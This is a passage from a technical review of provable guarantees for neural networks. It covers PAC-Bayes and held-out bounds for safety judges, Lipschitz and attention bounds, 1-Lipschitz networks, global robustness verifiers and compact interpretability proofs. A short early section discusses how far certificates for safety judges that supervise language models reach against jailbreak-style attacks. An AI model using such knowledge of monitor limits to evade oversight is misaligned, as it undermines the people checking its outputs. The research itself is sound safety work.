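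The tightest bounds in the paper, 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and 1.8% on MNIST, came from held-out tests, with a surrogate trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest. The PAC-Bayes bound for CIFAR-10 was close to a held-out test too. Its prior was a network trained on 60% or 70% of the data, and the KL divergence was only 1.6 nats, so the remaining data hardly changed the network and served mainly to test it.

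Measuring how often a network and its compressed copy disagree can also bound the difference between their error rates, even when neither has a useful bound on its own error. For two language models, Bazinet and colleagues showed that rounding the weights to 4 bits could raise the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

### One distribution, and only on average

A PAC-Bayes bound, like a held-out test, covers only the average error over the distribution the examples came from, which can be restrictive for a judge. Ten language models wrote the answers in Egida, so the certificate covers the mixture but none of the ten individually. The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B and those in Aegis from Mistral-7B, both released in 2023. A guarantee for a judge that supervises a current model would need labelled answers from that model.

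Egida consists of attempts to trick models into harmful answers, so the certificate covers attacks, but only on average and only if they resemble those in the dataset. The certificate also limits only the judge's mistakes, and other methods are needed to bound how often the supervised model produces something unsafe.

After a change of distribution, PAC-Bayes has no advantage over ordinary testing. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for new domains that requires labelled problems from the new domain. The adapter was fixed before those problems arrived, so the bound has no penalty for the adapter's length and is essentially the held-out test bound.

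### Why not just hold out some data?

With 10,000 examples, the held-out test's allowance is 0.012, far below the 0.06 for the 80-bit adapter, and the test works for any model, compressed or not. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are too scarce to set aside for testing, and that a test bound does not explain why a model generalises.

Their own comparison shows when the first reply holds. They set aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and computed test bounds from it. With very small test sets, the PAC-Bayes bounds were better by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test bounds became better on both datasets once about 10% of the data was set aside, roughly 80 examples for Egida and 130 for OpenAI Moderation. On Aegis, 1% was enough. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound differed by at most 0.03.

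A held-out test can also certify the more accurate judges. Lamb and colleagues measured test error on 196 further Egida examples. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for picking the best of six settings, gives error bounds of about 20% to 22% for the ordinary LoRA judges, while the PAC-Bayes bounds for the less accurate compact judges are 36% or more. So scarce labels are a reason to use PAC-Bayes bounds only when a developer can't set aside even a hundred or so labels for testing.

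It doesn't hold for Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Each training stage used 12,800 problems (200 steps of 64), and the smallest dataset has 438,908, so they could have set aside 4,096 unused problems without affecting training. By their formula for new domains, the guaranteed accuracy would then have been within about 2.4 points of the measured accuracy, and the guarantee could have covered the teachers too.

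The argument about insight is harder to judge. A test bound is the same for a thousand-bit and a million-bit adapter with equal test errors, whereas the PAC-Bayes bounds of Lamb and colleagues closely follow description length and depend little on base model size. But the formula includes description length and has no term for base model size, so much of this pattern is built in. The experiments do show that a change of 80 bits can be enough to adapt a capable judge to a new set of rules with moderate accuracy. The bound can also help choose between adapters. For one judge, Lamb and colleagues compared nine compact settings on each dataset. Picking the setting with the best bound gave an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% for picking the one with the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data.

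## Why are Lipschitz bounds on ordinary networks so large?

A global Lipschitz constant limits what an attacker can do with any single input, which a bound on average error does not. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has such a constant, unless it contains attention layers. All these networks therefore have robustness certificates in principle, but nobody knows the constant, and the upper bounds that are easy to compute are usually so large that the certificates are vacuous.

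### From margin to radius

Suppose a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm, and an attacker changes the input by δ. The vector of scores then moves by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. The attacker gains most by lowering the top score and raising the next one equally, which closes the gap between them by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

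In the l-infinity norm, each score can move by the full L‖δ‖, so the factor is 2 instead of √2. If a classifier compares a single score with a threshold, the factor is 1, and the radius is the score's distance from the threshold divided by L.

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the bounds for each layer. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 5, together they stretch them by at most a factor of 15. The factor for a linear layer is its spectral norm. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its factor is 1. For the whole network, the product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L. According to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), this bound already appeared in the work that first reported adversarial examples for deep image classifiers.

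### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units,

f(x) = 3·ReLU(3x) − 3·ReLU(3x − 3),

which predicts the positive class if f exceeds 4.5. The function is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 9 between 0 and 1, and stays at 9 from there on. At x = 2 the score is 9, which is 4.5 above the threshold.

The first layer turns x into 3x and 3x − 3. If x moves by 1, both numbers move by 3, so the pair moves a distance of √18. The second layer has weights 3 and −3, so its spectral norm is also √18. The product bound is therefore 18, which certifies a radius of 4.5/18 = 0.25. The true global constant is 9, the steepest slope anywhere, and it certifies a radius of 0.5. But the prediction only changes at x = 0.5, which is 1.5 away.

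The product bound is twice the true constant because the first layer's output doesn't move in the direction that the second layer stretches most. The second layer responds most strongly when its two inputs move in opposite directions, but the first layer always moves them in the same direction. If both units are on, their effects cancel. The slope is steepest when only one unit is on, where it is 3 × 3 = 9. For any network, the product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

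The remaining gap, between 0.5 and 1.5, comes from where the function is steep. The function is flat within a distance of 1 from x = 2, and the steep part lies beyond that. A bound based on a global constant must hold even if the steep part starts right at the input, so a better estimate of the constant can't close this gap.

### How much of the size is slack?

Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with 20 units per layer on two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the constant was about 6.6. With ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the constant was about 17. The gap grows with depth because each extra layer multiplies the bound by another factor of slack.

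For AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, the product bound was 36 million. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even a margin of 100 would certify a radius of only about 0.000002, roughly 1/2,000 of one pixel step.

The true constants of ordinary networks are also large, so slack explains only part of the problem. Brau and colleagues plotted an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose margin of 10.2 on one image fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The formula above implies that this network's constant is at least about 100. No method could certify a radius larger than 0.07 for that image.

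For most images, nobody knows how loose the bound is. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard CIFAR-10 classifier that got 85.3% of test images right. An attack limited to an l2 distance of 36/255, about 0.14, reduced this to 41.2%, while the certified accuracy at the same radius was 0%. The share of images on which the network is both right and robust at that radius could be anywhere from 0% to 41.2%.

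### What better estimates gain

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. The slope at an input depends on which units are on, and 100 units have about 10^30 on-off patterns. Some of those patterns don't occur for any input, which makes the search harder.

SeqLip accounts for the misaligned directions. It allows every ReLU pattern, including ones that can't occur, and finds the worst one for each pair of neighbouring layers separately. In an ideal case, where each layer strongly stretches only one direction and these directions are random, each layer of ReLUs would cut the bound by a factor of about π. A network with five linear layers has four layers of ReLUs, so its bound would fall almost a hundredfold. Real gains were smaller. For the ten-layer network, SeqLip lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, still more than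 a hundred times the true constant. For AlexNet, the figure fell from 36 million to about 5.5 million, but that calculation used approximations that could miss the worst pattern, so the lower figure is an estimate and can't support a certificate.

LipSDP, the method of *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), handles all the layers together. It relies on the fact that a ReLU passes on somewhere between none and all of a change in its input. In the two-unit network, suppose x increases by 1, so that the input to each ReLU rises by 3. Let u and v be the changes in the two ReLUs' outputs. Both lie between 0 and 3, so 3u − u² and 3v − v² can't be negative. The network's output changes by 3(u − v), and

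9(u − v)² ≤ 9(u − v)² + 18(3u − u²) + 18(3v − v²) = 54(u + v) − 9(u + v)² ≤ 81.

The output therefore changes by at most 9, which is the true constant. SeqLip also finds 9 here. The tightness of the bound depends on the multipliers, which here are 18 and 18. LipSDP finds the best ones by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that computers can solve in polynomial time.

Polynomial time can still be too slow for large networks. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's one large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which speeds up the computation without losing accuracy. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product bound.

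These estimates are all global. Huang and colleagues instead bound the constant within a small region around each input. They find the ReLUs that stay off throughout the region, delete the matching rows and columns from the weight matrices, and multiply the norms of the reduced matrices. In the two-unit network, this gives the correct local constant of 0 around x = −1, where both units are off. Around x = 2 both units are on, so nothing can be deleted and the bound remains 18, although the function is flat there too. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to a CIFAR-10 network already trained to have a small global bound, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Using the local bound during training raised it to 54.3%.

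### Attention has no finite constant

Most language models are transformers, networks that represent each piece of text, or token, as a vector and exchange information between tokens through attention. For each token, an attention head computes a score against every token it can read, uses softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' contents. In standard dot-product attention, the score is the dot product of the two tokens' vectors after each has passed through a linear map.

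*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The argument works even when each token is a single number. Suppose three tokens have values t, R and −R, and the score for each pair is the product of their values. At t = 0, all the first token's scores are zero, so it averages the three values equally and its output is 0. If t increases slightly, the weight shifts towards R and away from −R, and the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2R²)/3. That rate is 67 for R = 10 and about 6,700 for R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant covers all inputs, and the product bound for the whole transformer is infinite.

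Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this as no great restriction, because the set of real inputs is finite anyway. But a finite constant can still be very large. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the bounds grow with both the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. One such bound, from Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, is

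‖V‖·√N·(1 + 2R²‖A‖)

for N tokens of length at most R, where V is the matrix that produces the contents and A the one that produces the scores. For 1,000 tokens of 768 numbers each, with a typical size of 1, and matrices of norm 1, this comes to about 49,000 for a single head.

Most transformers rescale each token's vector before attention (layer normalisation), which limits R. However, Brau and colleagues note that the rescaling becomes extremely steep for tokens whose vector entries are almost equal.

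### A transformer with a bound of 10^264

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text while keeping the Lipschitz bound finite throughout. They removed layer normalisation, scaled down the attention scores, and replaced the usual sum of a layer's input and output with a weighted average. After every training step, they capped the norms of the weight matrices.

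To calculate the bound, they first worked out how large the token vectors could become in each layer. They then used those sizes to bound each attention layer's constant, and combined the constants. With a cap of 1, the vectors can't grow, so the bound stays small at any depth. If the cap is higher, the possible sizes grow from layer to layer, which also increases the factors that are multiplied to get the bound.

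| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy at predicting the next token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary baseline) | Infinite | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The row for a cap of 8 shows the most accurate of three variants. The last column gives the largest activation (a number computed inside the network) that Newhouse and colleagues observed on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

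The model with a bound of 10 has a substantial guarantee but gets only about half as many tokens right as the baseline. The model that matches the baseline has a bound so large that its guarantee is vacuous: a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly 10^−263, and any change that small disappears when a computer rounds its numbers.

Yet that model's activations never exceeded 160 on the batch, about a thousandth of the baseline's maximum. They should have been far larger if the layers regularly came close to their worst cases at the same time. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound may be loose. That seems right, because the calculation uses the worst case at every layer, as the product bound does in the two-unit network.

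However, small activations don't prove that the true constant is small. A function that stays between 0 and 1 still has a Lipschitz constant of at least a billion if it climbs from 0 to 1 while its input moves by a billionth. The batch was also ordinary text, and an attacker would look for worse inputs. We can't tell from either 10^264 or 160 whether this model's true constant is modest or enormous.

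Enforced bounds were more useful on smaller networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple CIFAR-10 classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. A 2-million-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. But according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional image classifiers.

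### Local bounds for attention

Since attention is steep only for some inputs, recent work bounds it locally. Yudin and colleagues derived a second bound that depends on how a head distributes its weights. The softmax is most sensitive when a token splits its attention evenly between two others, and hardly sensitive when nearly all the weight is on one token or spread evenly over many. On 5,000 photographs, the new bound was tighter than earlier ones in every layer of ViT-L, a large image transformer. But it bounds the slope only at a single input, and a certificate would need a bound on the largest slope anywhere in a region.

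*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds the change in an attention head's output over a whole region without using a Lipschitz constant. The paper traces the difficulty to the score, which multiplies two varying tokens together, and not to the softmax. If the token attending to the others is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case quickly. If that token varies too, the problem can be NP-hard even with only two tokens, so Ataei computes an upper bound whose error shrinks with the square of the region's radius.

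On every head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, this bound was tighter than those from linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Linear bound propagation is a standard way of enclosing a network's outputs. The tighter bound is slow to compute, taking a median of over six minutes for one head reading 13 tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and a certificate for the whole model would also have to carry the bounds from each layer to the next.

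## When is a guarantee over all inputs informative?

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's Lipschitz constant small or easy to compute. But designers can build both properties into a network, and a bound that covers every input can then certify most images in a standard test set.

### Layers that preserve distance

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so its spectral norm is 1. Orthogonal layers stretch every direction equally, so they avoid the slack that misaligned directions caused in the two-unit network, and the product bound stays at 1 for any number of these layers.

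The functions between the layers also affect the margins. A ReLU has slope 0 for negative values, so a deep stack of ReLUs tends to flatten the network's output and shrink the margins. Many designers instead use the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1, or sort the values in small groups.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 means little by itself. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions, but the margins shrink by the same factor and the certified radii don't change. Training therefore has to produce large margins while the constant stays fixed. One method that Brau and colleagues describe subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss. A typical amount is √2·L·ε, the most an attacker could reduce the margin by moving the input a distance of ε. The loss then becomes small only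 if the correct class would still have the highest score after the strongest possible attack within that distance.

The choice of ε involves a trade-off. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares several 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. One called AOL classifies 71.6% of test images correctly and certifies 49.0% at an l2 radius of 108/255. The smallest network the paper introduces classifies 81.5% correctly but certifies only 45.9% at that radius.

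### A class for inputs that are too close to call

No useful classifier can be robust at every input, because some inputs lie right next to the boundary between two classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, deal with this by adding a class that means "abstain". If j is the class with the highest score y_j, and K_i is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of class i's score, the score for abstaining is

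the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all other classes i.

The network compares y_j, the score of its predicted class, with the highest score that any other class could reach, relative to y_j, if an attacker moved the input by ε. If y_j is still higher, no such change can alter the prediction. Otherwise the network abstains. "Abstain" is never the correct label in the training data, so an ordinary loss penalises both wrong answers and right answers that the network can't certify.

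The resulting guarantee covers all pairs of inputs. If the network gives two inputs different answers and abstains on neither, the inputs are more than 2ε apart. As Leino and colleagues note, a network that always abstains also satisfies this guarantee, so it is informative only if the network usually answers.

How often the network answers depends on how tight the bound is. The two-unit network's score rises from 0 to 9 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its class switches at x = 0.5. For ε = 0.3 and the true constant of 9, the network abstains only when x is between 0.2 and 0.8, which are exactly the inputs within 0.3 of the boundary. With the product bound of 18, it would have to abstain whenever the score is within 5.4 of the threshold of 4.5. All scores from 0 to 9 are within that range, so the network would never answer.

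Global certificates need not be weaker than local ones, even though a local Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the global one. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies all of them at radius ε with its global constant.

The proof constructs the second classifier. If two points have different predictions and both have certificates at radius ε, their neighbourhoods can't overlap, so the points are more than 2ε apart. The second classifier puts its boundary halfway between points of different classes and uses the distance to the boundary as its score, which never changes faster than the input does. In the two-unit network, the function is flat within a distance of 1 from the points −1 and 2, so local constants certify a radius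 of 1 at both, while the global constant certifies only 0.5. The function x − 0.5 makes the same two predictions and has a global constant of 1, which certifies a radius of 1.5 at both points.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. Even if it does, the computed bound on the classifier's constant may be too loose to use. The theorem also covers only the listed points. The constructed classifier gives every other input the class of the nearest listed point, which may be a poor way to classify new photographs.

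Training worked well on simple images. Leino and colleagues certified 63% of MNIST test digits at an l2 radius of 1.58, which is large enough to turn any two pixels from black to white.

### Scaling to two billion parameters

For years, 1-Lipschitz networks stayed small and did badly on large datasets. One obstacle was the computation needed to keep their matrices orthogonal, since an ordinary training step makes them non-orthogonal. Some methods add a penalty that only brings the matrices close to orthogonal. Others compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers each time the network runs in training, which takes a lot of computation.

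Hu and colleagues instead make each training step a small rotation, so an orthogonal matrix stays orthogonal. Computing a rotation exactly is slow, but the steps are so small that the first few terms of a series are accurate enough. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

Their network, LipNeXt, also has no convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix channels. It takes the absolute value of some channels, and at the end reduces each channel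 to the length of its vector of values. Each of these operations has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images and certified accuracy at each l2 radius. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for the two radii.

| Test images | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
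| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 40.2% | – | – | – | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

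On CIFAR-10 these guarantees are clearly informative. At a radius of 36/255, the ordinary classifier that Huang and colleagues tested had no certified images, while the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has nearly the same accuracy and certifies 73.2%. The loss of ordinary accuracy can also be small. The best LipNeXt, trained with synthetic images, reaches 92.7%, compared with 94.2% for the standard classifier in Bazinet and colleagues' experiments.

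The loss of accuracy is much larger on ImageNet. The 30 ordinary classifiers that Than and Phan examined classified between 70% and 88% of test images correctly. LipNeXt classifies 57.0% correctly when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for the larger one.

The certified regions are also small. Within an l2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps, or 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by one step each. Changing every colour value by one step in an ImageNet photograph at the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels is an l2 distance of about 1.5, which is outside even the larger radius.

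Larger networks can improve certified accuracy, but not in every setting. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while making a narrower version four times as deep added less than one point. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, the larger network did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Extra data may matter as much as size. BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, certified 40.7% of ImageNet at radius 36/255 with the help of synthetic images, half a point less than the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt did without them. At radius 1, LipNeXt had a clearer advantage, certifying 22.4% compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network in the comparison.

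LipNeXt has no attention layers, so its size doesn't show that the approach works for language models. Standard attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz-bounded transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

### Claims about confident predictions only

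Another way to make a guarantee over all inputs achievable is to leave out predictions that the network makes with low confidence. A classifier's scores can be converted into probabilities with softmax, and the highest of these probabilities is the confidence. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, study two versions of this guarantee. Both concern every pair of inputs x and y that differ by at most ε in each of their numbers:

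- In the asymmetric version, if the confidence at x is above a threshold τ, the network must predict the same class at y.
- In the symmetric version, the network must predict the same class if its confidence is above τ at both x and y.

A classifier with scores x and 0 shows the difference. It predicts the first class when x is positive, and its confidence exceeds 75% when x is more than ln 3 (about 1.0986) away from zero. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric version holds because any two inputs with opposite predictions and confidence above 75% are more than 2.1 apart. The asymmetric version fails because the input 1.1 has confidence just above 75% but is only 1.5 away from −0.4, where the classifier predicts the other class with 60% confidence. The symmetric version is enough if the system rejects every low-confidence answer or passes it to a person.

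Confidence above τ implies a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 4.6 for τ = 0.99. At this threshold, the asymmetric guarantee holds if no change of size ε can remove a margin of 4.6. For ε = 0.001, a Lipschitz constant of up to about 2,300 in the l-infinity norm is enough to ensure this. The guarantee can therefore hold even for quite a steep network, but only because ε is so small.

Either version can also be vacuous, because a network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies both, whatever it predicts. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100, for example, leaves its predictions unchanged but brings its confidence close to that of a random guess. A proof for a given τ therefore means little unless we also know how often the network's confidence exceeds τ on real inputs.

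### Why the verifier needs two copies

A local certificate fixes one of the two inputs, so a verifier only has to follow the other through the network. For a guarantee over all inputs, both inputs vary, and the verifier has to compare two runs of the same network. The obvious method computes a range of possible outputs for each run separately and then subtracts the ranges, but this discards the information that the inputs were close together. In an example from Athavale and colleagues, two copies of a tiny network receive identical inputs. Subtracting the separate ranges allows a difference of up to 1 at one of the units, although the true difference is always zero.

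Their program, TwoSafe, also passes a third enclosure, containing the difference between the two runs, through the layers. In the example, this gives a difference of exactly zero. If the final enclosures are inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the set of input pairs into smaller, slightly overlapping sets and tries again. The overlap keeps it from missing pairs with one input on each side of a split.

Earlier verifiers for this property handled networks with about 15 ReLU units, while TwoSafe handled up to 500. For each network, the table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe completed a proof for ε = 0.001 within two hours. Athavale and colleagues did not try thresholds below 0.6.

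| Task | Inputs | ReLU units | Lowest τ, asymmetric | Lowest τ, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The proofs for the activity network cover its whole normalised input space, where every sensor value is between −1 and 1. They took between 1 and 13 seconds, and a penalty on large weights during training probably helped. When ε rose to 0.01, which is 1/200 of each input's range, the asymmetric proof succeeded only at a threshold of 0.99. TwoSafe found two inputs within 0.01 of each other that the network assigned to different activities, both with confidence above 0.6.

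The aircraft result covers much less than the full input space, because the proof restricts three of the five input variables to narrow ranges. At the lowest thresholds, the proof still took almost the full two hours.

In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results for networks with up to 9,518 neurons. They prove a different property, that two nearby inputs never produce outputs that differ by more than a set amount. Their program also tracks differences between two runs, and splits a hard problem by whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. On the largest network, it solved 50 of 156 problems, including those a simpler method could already solve.

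Those larger numbers don't amount to a guarantee over all images, because for the image networks both inputs must lie within 2 to 12 pixel steps of one chosen image. The guarantee covers every pair in that neighbourhood, which is more than a local certificate covers, but it doesn't apply to other photographs. In 2026, the largest network with a confidence-based proof over its full input space was therefore still tiny compared with LipNeXt.

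### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

A third kind of guarantee applies only to a model's average performance over all inputs. If a task has finitely many possible inputs, running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether knowing how a model works allows a shorter proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

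Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the models got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences right. Checking every sequence is feasible here, but each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64.

The models had learned a simple way to find the largest number. A number's attention score rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on which number the model is attending from. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 60 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as 50. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which is nearly always the largest number. A direct path that bypasses the attention head has little effect.

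Gross and colleagues used this knowledge in several steps. The first relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the model is right on every sequence that ends in 12, has 60 as its largest number and otherwise contains only 5s, or only 20s. It must then also be right on sequences that mix 5s and 20s, such as 5, 20, 60, 12. A proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The proof can also calculate the contributions of the attention head and the direct path once and reuse them. This cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million, and the proof still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

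Shorter proofs avoid checking even these sequences one by one. For numbers well below the largest, for example, the proof assumes the most harmful value instead of the actual one. Taking such worst cases separately can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a model contributes 10y and another −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10, because the first minimum uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 1. The proof can avoid this by moving the part of one term that depends only on y into the other term before taking minimums.

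The table shows how the guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the 151 models, changes with the method. "Operations" means the approximate number of arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use worst cases for small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
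| The same, without moving shared terms together | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct path, with a tailored error bound | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Approximate the direct path, with only a generic error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

A model that always answers 63 would be right on about 6% of sequences. A guarantee of 35% accuracy rules out such a model, while one of 0.0003% is vacuous. Approximating the direct path saves little work here, but it shows how much a bound can depend on how the proof handles errors.

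### What the explanation leaves out

An explanation never accounts for every number in the weights. In these models, one dominant pattern determines the attention scores and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof can use that pattern and treat the remainder as error, but the bound must then allow for the worst effect that error could have. Among models checked with the same kind of proof, those with a more dominant pattern tended to get better bounds.

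The difficulty comes when a proof approximates several matrices, each with a small remainder. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of the matrices that produce the attention scores with its dominant pattern. Without knowing how the remainders combine, they had to assume that the remainders reinforced one another as much as possible. Their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. The Lipschitz product bound also fails because it combines the worst cases of separate parts. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in a real network. They suggest that future work might have to replace worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates for typical cases.

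Testing a model on random inputs takes less work than a compact proof if the goal is only to learn its accuracy. By the test formula, 10,000 random sequences would be enough to guarantee about 98.7% accuracy for a typical model here, with 95% confidence, without anyone needing to understand the model. A proof removes the uncertainty from sampling, and its length and tightness measure how good the explanation of the model is. But it needs an exact description of the inputs and the correct answers, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful reply.

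Measuring explanations has already proved useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams' incompatible accounts of how networks learn group operations (rules for combining elements, such as doing one rearrangement of objects after another). *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a new account and turns it and earlier ones into proofs. The new account gave tighter accuracy bounds from shorter proofs, which is evidence that it describes the networks better.

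So far people have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes building the proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, but leaves a complete formal proof of this kind to future work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe informative compact proofs for much larger models as an open problem.

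## How is a local certificate computed, and how far does it reach?

Guarantees over all inputs work best for networks designed to have them. A local certificate covers much less, often just the neighbourhood of one image, so it is possible for many more networks. Researchers compute local certificates in two main ways. Bound propagation takes a region of inputs and computes, layer by layer, bounds that enclose every possible output. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input, without using the network's internals.

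### Intervals

The two-unit network from the discussion of Lipschitz bounds is a good test case. Its score is

f(x) = 3·ReLU(3x) − 3·ReLU(3x − 3),

and it predicts the positive class if the score exceeds 4.5. At x = 2 the score is 9, and the prediction only changes at x = 0.5, so a perfect method would certify a radius of 1.5.

Interval propagation replaces every number in the network with the lowest and highest values it could take. Suppose x is within r of 2, where r is at most 1. The input to the first unit is then between 6 − 3r and 6 + 3r, and the input to the second is between 3 − 3r and 3 + 3r. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs pass both on unchanged. To find the lowest possible score, the method combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second:

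3(6 − 3r) − 3(3 + 3r) = 9 − 18r.

This exceeds 4.5 only if r is below 0.25, so intervals certify a sixth of the true radius, the same as the product of spectral norms did. The bound combines the first unit's lowest value, at x = 2 − r, with the second unit's highest value, at x = 2 + r, which can't occur together because both units receive the same x. Intervals record the range of each number separately and lose the connection between them. In a deep network this loss can happen at every layer. But intervals are fast, taking only about twice as much computation as running the network normally.

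### Straight lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each unit with a formula in x. The only difficulty is the bend in the ReLU. If a unit's input h is never negative in the region, its output is exactly h, and if h is never positive, its output is exactly 0. A unit whose input can have either sign is called unstable. For an unstable unit with h between l and u, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of certification methods, give the usual enclosure between two straight lines:

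αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

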